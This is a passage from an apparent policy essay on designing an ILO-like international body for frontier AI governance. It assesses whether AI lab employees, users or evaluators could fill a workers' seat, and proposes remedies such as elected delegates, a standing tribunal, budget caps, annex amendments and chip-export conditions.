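| Prediction | ILO record alone | Adjusted for AI | Main reason for the change |
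|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption takes at least two years | 85% | 80% | A serious AI accident could frighten governments into acting |
| The United States or China stays out | 95% | 85% | Each has reason to fear the other's AI |
| Publicity alone changes little | 80% | 75% | Developers depend on customers and staff, though few of the staff have unions |
| Developers challenge the supervisors | 60% | 70% | General rules and fast-changing models leave more to interpret |
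| A large payer uses its money | 75% | 80% | There are fewer rich contributors |

### Who could fill the third seat

#### Employees of AI companies

AI workers have so far come closest to a collective voice with "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading developers published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Much the same problem led industrialists to call for labour treaties in the 1830s.

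akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. By early August it had 1,324. The statement shows that staff at rival companies can agree on a common request, which is a real achievement in such a competitive industry.

The statement is much weaker evidence that they could fill a seat independent of their employers. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Amodei, who as a chief executive would sit with the Employers' group at the ILO. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

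The signatories are also a small minority. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% overall. Union membership is also low in most rich countries, but union members, unlike the signatories, elect leaders who can negotiate for them.

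The signatories would also find it hard to give a delegate instructions because, as The Decoder points out, they disagree among themselves. One OpenAI researcher who signed thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while another signatory at the company opposes stopping. Although a text of a few sentences can cover both positions, a delegate voting on a particular limit could not represent both.

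Other campaigns have been more independent of management. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to form a recognised union. In a May vote of Communication Workers Union members there, not of all staff, 98% backed seeking recognition (CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026)). Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation service (Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*).

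On 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind. The result would be legally binding on the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that it would cover 1,200 staff and that organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology for automated killing. The request that Google turned down was for bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, so even a recognised union might have to fight separately for the right to refuse work.

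If the staff win, they will have members, elected leaders and a legal right to negotiate, which is most of what the ILO requires of a workers' organisation, but they will be only one union in one city. Silicon Valley's white-collar workers have mostly stayed out of unions, as KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) notes. A union of AI engineers would also represent people whose income depends on their employers' success. Their interests differ from those of people who lose their jobs to AI, or of the data labellers who have already organised as platform workers.

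#### Users and evaluators

Users are the least organised candidates. They include businesses, schoolchildren and governments. Consumer associations could speak for some of them, but AI also affects people who never use it, and users may want cheaper and more capable models while other people bear the risk.

Evaluators such as METR know the technology better than any other outside group. But they depend on developers for access, and they would have a conflict of interest if they voted on rules and then tested whether companies complied. They would be more useful as advisers to the supervisors.

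None of these groups could fill a third of the seats today the way unions do at the ILO. Civil society organisations could take those seats in the meantime, as they do at EITI, but they would have a weaker claim to represent anyone.

### What better design could change

#### Choosing the delegates

To avoid government-controlled delegates like Fascist Italy's, an AI body could let each group elect its own representatives, as the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) does. It would also need a way to keep out groups set up by a company or government. Applicants could disclose their funding and membership. The full membership decides objections at the ILO, but an AI body could have an independent panel decide them.

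This would not remove outside influence. Cihon and colleagues observe that a central body gives lobbyists one convenient target. But splitting the work among many bodies favors rich companies and countries, because only they can send people to every meeting.

#### A standing interpreter

A permanent tribunal, which the ILO has never set up, would deal with disputes over the supervisors' authority more directly. The founders of an AI body should create one at the start, let any of the three groups refer questions to it, and require it to rule within perhaps 90 days. Developers might then challenge the supervisors more often, because doing so would be easy, but they would have less reason to stop other work in protest, as the Employers' group did in 2012.

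Developers may refuse to accept such a tribunal if they expect to lose. They would find it harder to object before the body exists, when nobody knows which cases will come up.

#### Funding

Assessed funding, meaning compulsory contributions set by a formula, is a common way to limit donor influence. It has not stopped the United States from falling into arrears at the ILO, so an AI body would need additional protection.

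A cap on each country's share of the budget would make an AI body less dependent on its largest contributor. The American share of the ILO's budget is 22%, so under a 10% cap, losing the largest contributor would leave a gap less than half the size of the one the ILO faces now. Other members would have to pay more in normal years. A reserve equal to a year's spending would also give the body time to adjust to a lost contribution. Developers could pay a levy, but it should go through governments or into a common fund so that no company could threaten to stop its own payment.

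#### Faster amendments

The first amendments to the Maritime Labour Convention took about 31 months to come into force after the Conference approved them, even under the convention's faster procedure. An AI body could keep its principles in the treaty, put technical limits in an annex, and give states three months to object to changes in the annex.

Cihon and colleagues suggest further ways to keep an institution up to date, including periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless members renew it. They cite the ILO's trouble reforming its participation rules in the 1990s as an example of how hard it can be to repair an institution later. They think a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system.

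Sunset clauses have a serious flaw when one group can easily block a vote. In the equal-thirds body, developers and one ally could end a safety rule by refusing to renew it. A safer version would keep the old rule in force until members agreed on a replacement. The body could also add new subjects one at a time. For example, a state could then accept rules on reporting accidents without accepting limits on training.

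#### Conditions on chips and cloud services

Of the five remedies, market-access conditions have the best record, in shipping and diamonds. For AI, members could sell advanced chips only to countries that followed the rules. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could refuse large orders from developers without a certificate, much as port inspectors can detain a ship. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and limit non-members' access to essential inputs.

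Critics object that a club of advanced states would deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, and they say the same of the nuclear regime. The conditions would also do little about models that had already leaked, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

A bigger difficulty is that the threat of exclusion works best on countries that depend on others for computing power. Panama and Liberia could not keep their shipping registries without access to foreign ports. The United States designs most of the leading AI chips and China is trying to make its own, so the two countries that matter most would have the least to fear. But American chip designers still rely heavily on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, which gives other governments some leverage over the United States if they are willing to use it.
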